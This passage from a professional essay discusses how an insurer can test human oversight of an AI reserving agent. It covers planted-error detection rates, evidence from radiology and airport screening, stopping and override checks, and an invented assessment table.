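Suppose the reviewers find 14 of the 20 planted errors. The detection rate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the test can't show whether they usually find about half of such errors or five in six. If they found 17 out of 20 six months later, the improvement could easily be luck. If they found 70 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 78%, but few reserving teams could fit 100 planted errors into a year.

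The 70% also depends on which errors the actuary planted. If ten were obvious and ten subtle, the reviewers may have found all the obvious ones and only four of the subtle ones. The firm should report the two results separately, because it can raise the overall figure by planting easier errors.

A clear fall in the detection rate for planted errors, over several tests of similar difficulty, would be convincing evidence that review is weakening. Botchey calls undetected planted errors "conclusive evidence" of this, which is too strong for a single miss because good reviewers miss some errors too.

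### Experience in hospitals and airports

Published trials that slip known errors into auditors' live work are hard to find, and Botchey notes that nobody has yet run a controlled study of how actuaries' reviews weaken over time. The best examples of trials with planted errors involve people who examine images.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested 14 radiologists at a large hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the radiologists' normal screening work. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an added case. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the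 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the rarity of cancer, so the researchers can't be certain that rarity caused the whole gap. Whatever the cause, if an insurer's reviewers take a test in a training room, knowing that many of the cases are wrong, the results will probably overstate how well they perform in their daily work.

To protect patients, the researchers gave the added scans fictitious names and numbers and kept them out of official reports. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report learned at that point that the case was a test. All 14 radiologists had agreed beforehand to take part, so a test can still work when people know in general that one is under way. Evans and colleagues think hospitals could use the method routinely to check quality, although setting it up even once was hard work.

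Many airports run such tests every day. Their software projects stored images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

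The 88% may be partly due to poor fakes. Screeners rated 34% of the images as unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. They rated 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray as unrealistic, but only 8% of those projected onto bags. A reserving test could have the same flaw if the planted factor didn't match the total below it. The reviewer would notice the mismatch without having judged the factor, so whoever plants an error has to rerun the calculations.

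Using such tests to judge individuals takes a lot of data. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining many results and using a large, representative set of threats. An insurer that plants 20 errors a year among four actuaries has about five results for each, which is far too few to appraise anyone. It should use the results to improve the review process instead.

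A good score on planted images also doesn't guarantee that the whole checkpoint works. ABC News reported that undercover testers in the United States beat airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. In one, a screener patted down a tester and missed a fake bomb taped to the tester's back. The two results aren't comparable, since the American tests covered machines, searches and procedures as well as X-ray images. Roth (2016) testified to the US Senate about covert tests of this kind and blamed a combination of technology failures and human error.

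An insurer could test its oversight as a whole by feeding faulty vehicle data into a copy of its pricing system and seeing who reacts. Someone should also check the test itself. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, the agency that runs American airport security found faults in its own covert testing in 2015.

### Can reviewers use their authority?

A reviewer who finds an error must be able to act on it. The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute give the example of a bank's AI agent, where someone outside the business line has a mandate to stop the system. A firm that gives someone this mandate should test whether they can use it. Internal audit could ask them to stop a copy of the model without help. The test may show that their login doesn't allow it, or that only an engineer in the pricing team knows how. It should include their deputy, who may have to stop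 the model when they are away.

The firm should also trace an override to the final figure. When an actuary changes the agent's tail factor from 1.02 to 1.05, the new reserve of £25 million should reach a test copy of the ledger and the capital model as well as the report. Botchey proposes making such a change at each type of judgement point. In pricing, the tester should check the amount on the customer's bill and whether the next renewal reverts to the model's price.

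Finding out what happens to people who delay a launch is harder. Internal audit could list every launch in the past three years that someone tried to postpone, then check whether the objection reached the approval committee and what happened to that person's appraisal, bonus and next project. There will be only a few cases, and a validator who left may just have found a better job. If nobody objected to any of 15 launches, either the models were all good or people have learned not to object, and private interviews are probably the only way to tell which.

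Comparing a validator's drafts with the final report can help a firm judge whether the validator is independent. If a draft calls a fault "serious" and the final report calls it "minor", new evidence should explain the change. If the wording changed after a meeting with the head of pricing and there was no new evidence, the validator may be less independent than the organisation chart suggests.

### An assessment of one model

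Suppose the insurer tests its oversight of the reserving agent for the £100 million motor injury class. The agent makes its own choices, and an actuary reviews the finished report before she signs it. These are the invented results:

| Test | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Override of the tail factor | The report changes to £25m, but the test ledger still receives £22m | Block |
| Planted errors: wrong factors | Found 8 of 8 | Accept |
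| Planted errors: missing or duplicate payments | Found 5 of 6 | Accept and test again |
| Planted errors: analyses left out of the report | Found 1 of 6 | Block |
| Stopping the agent | The actuary's deputy does it in four minutes | Accept |
| Review time | Two hours for 60 judgement points | Repair |
| Written reasons for overrides | Present for 7 of 12 | Repair |
| Draft and final validation reports | One serious finding became minor without new evidence | Restore the finding, then decide |

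A failure should block the model's use if it could let a material error into the accounts and no other control would stop it. The ledger fault qualifies because the actuary would sign a report showing £25 million while the accounts contained £22 million, and her review would have had no effect.

The reviewers found only one of the six missing analyses, although they found 14 of the 20 planted errors overall. The 95% interval for the detection rate on missing analyses is about 3% to 56%, so even at the upper end reviewers would miss more than two in five. The developers should add the compulsory list of attempted analyses that Botchey recommends. The firm should then repeat the test with new omissions, since the reviewers now know the old ones.

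The two repairs can wait for a fixed deadline, perhaps next quarter. The two-hour review time is a warning sign rather than a proven failure, because the reviewers found every wrong factor in that time. The missing reasons make it harder to learn from past overrides, but they don't cause errors in this quarter's accounts.

The insurer should find out why the finding was softened before anyone lifts the block. The head of validation should restore the original wording and ask the approval committee to consider the finding again. If the validator changed it under pressure, her reports on every other model she has tested are also in doubt, and the insurer should review them.

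In the meantime, the actuary can set the reserve herself with the chain-ladder method, as she did before the insurer had the agent. If that takes her four extra days at £60 an hour, it costs less than £2,000.
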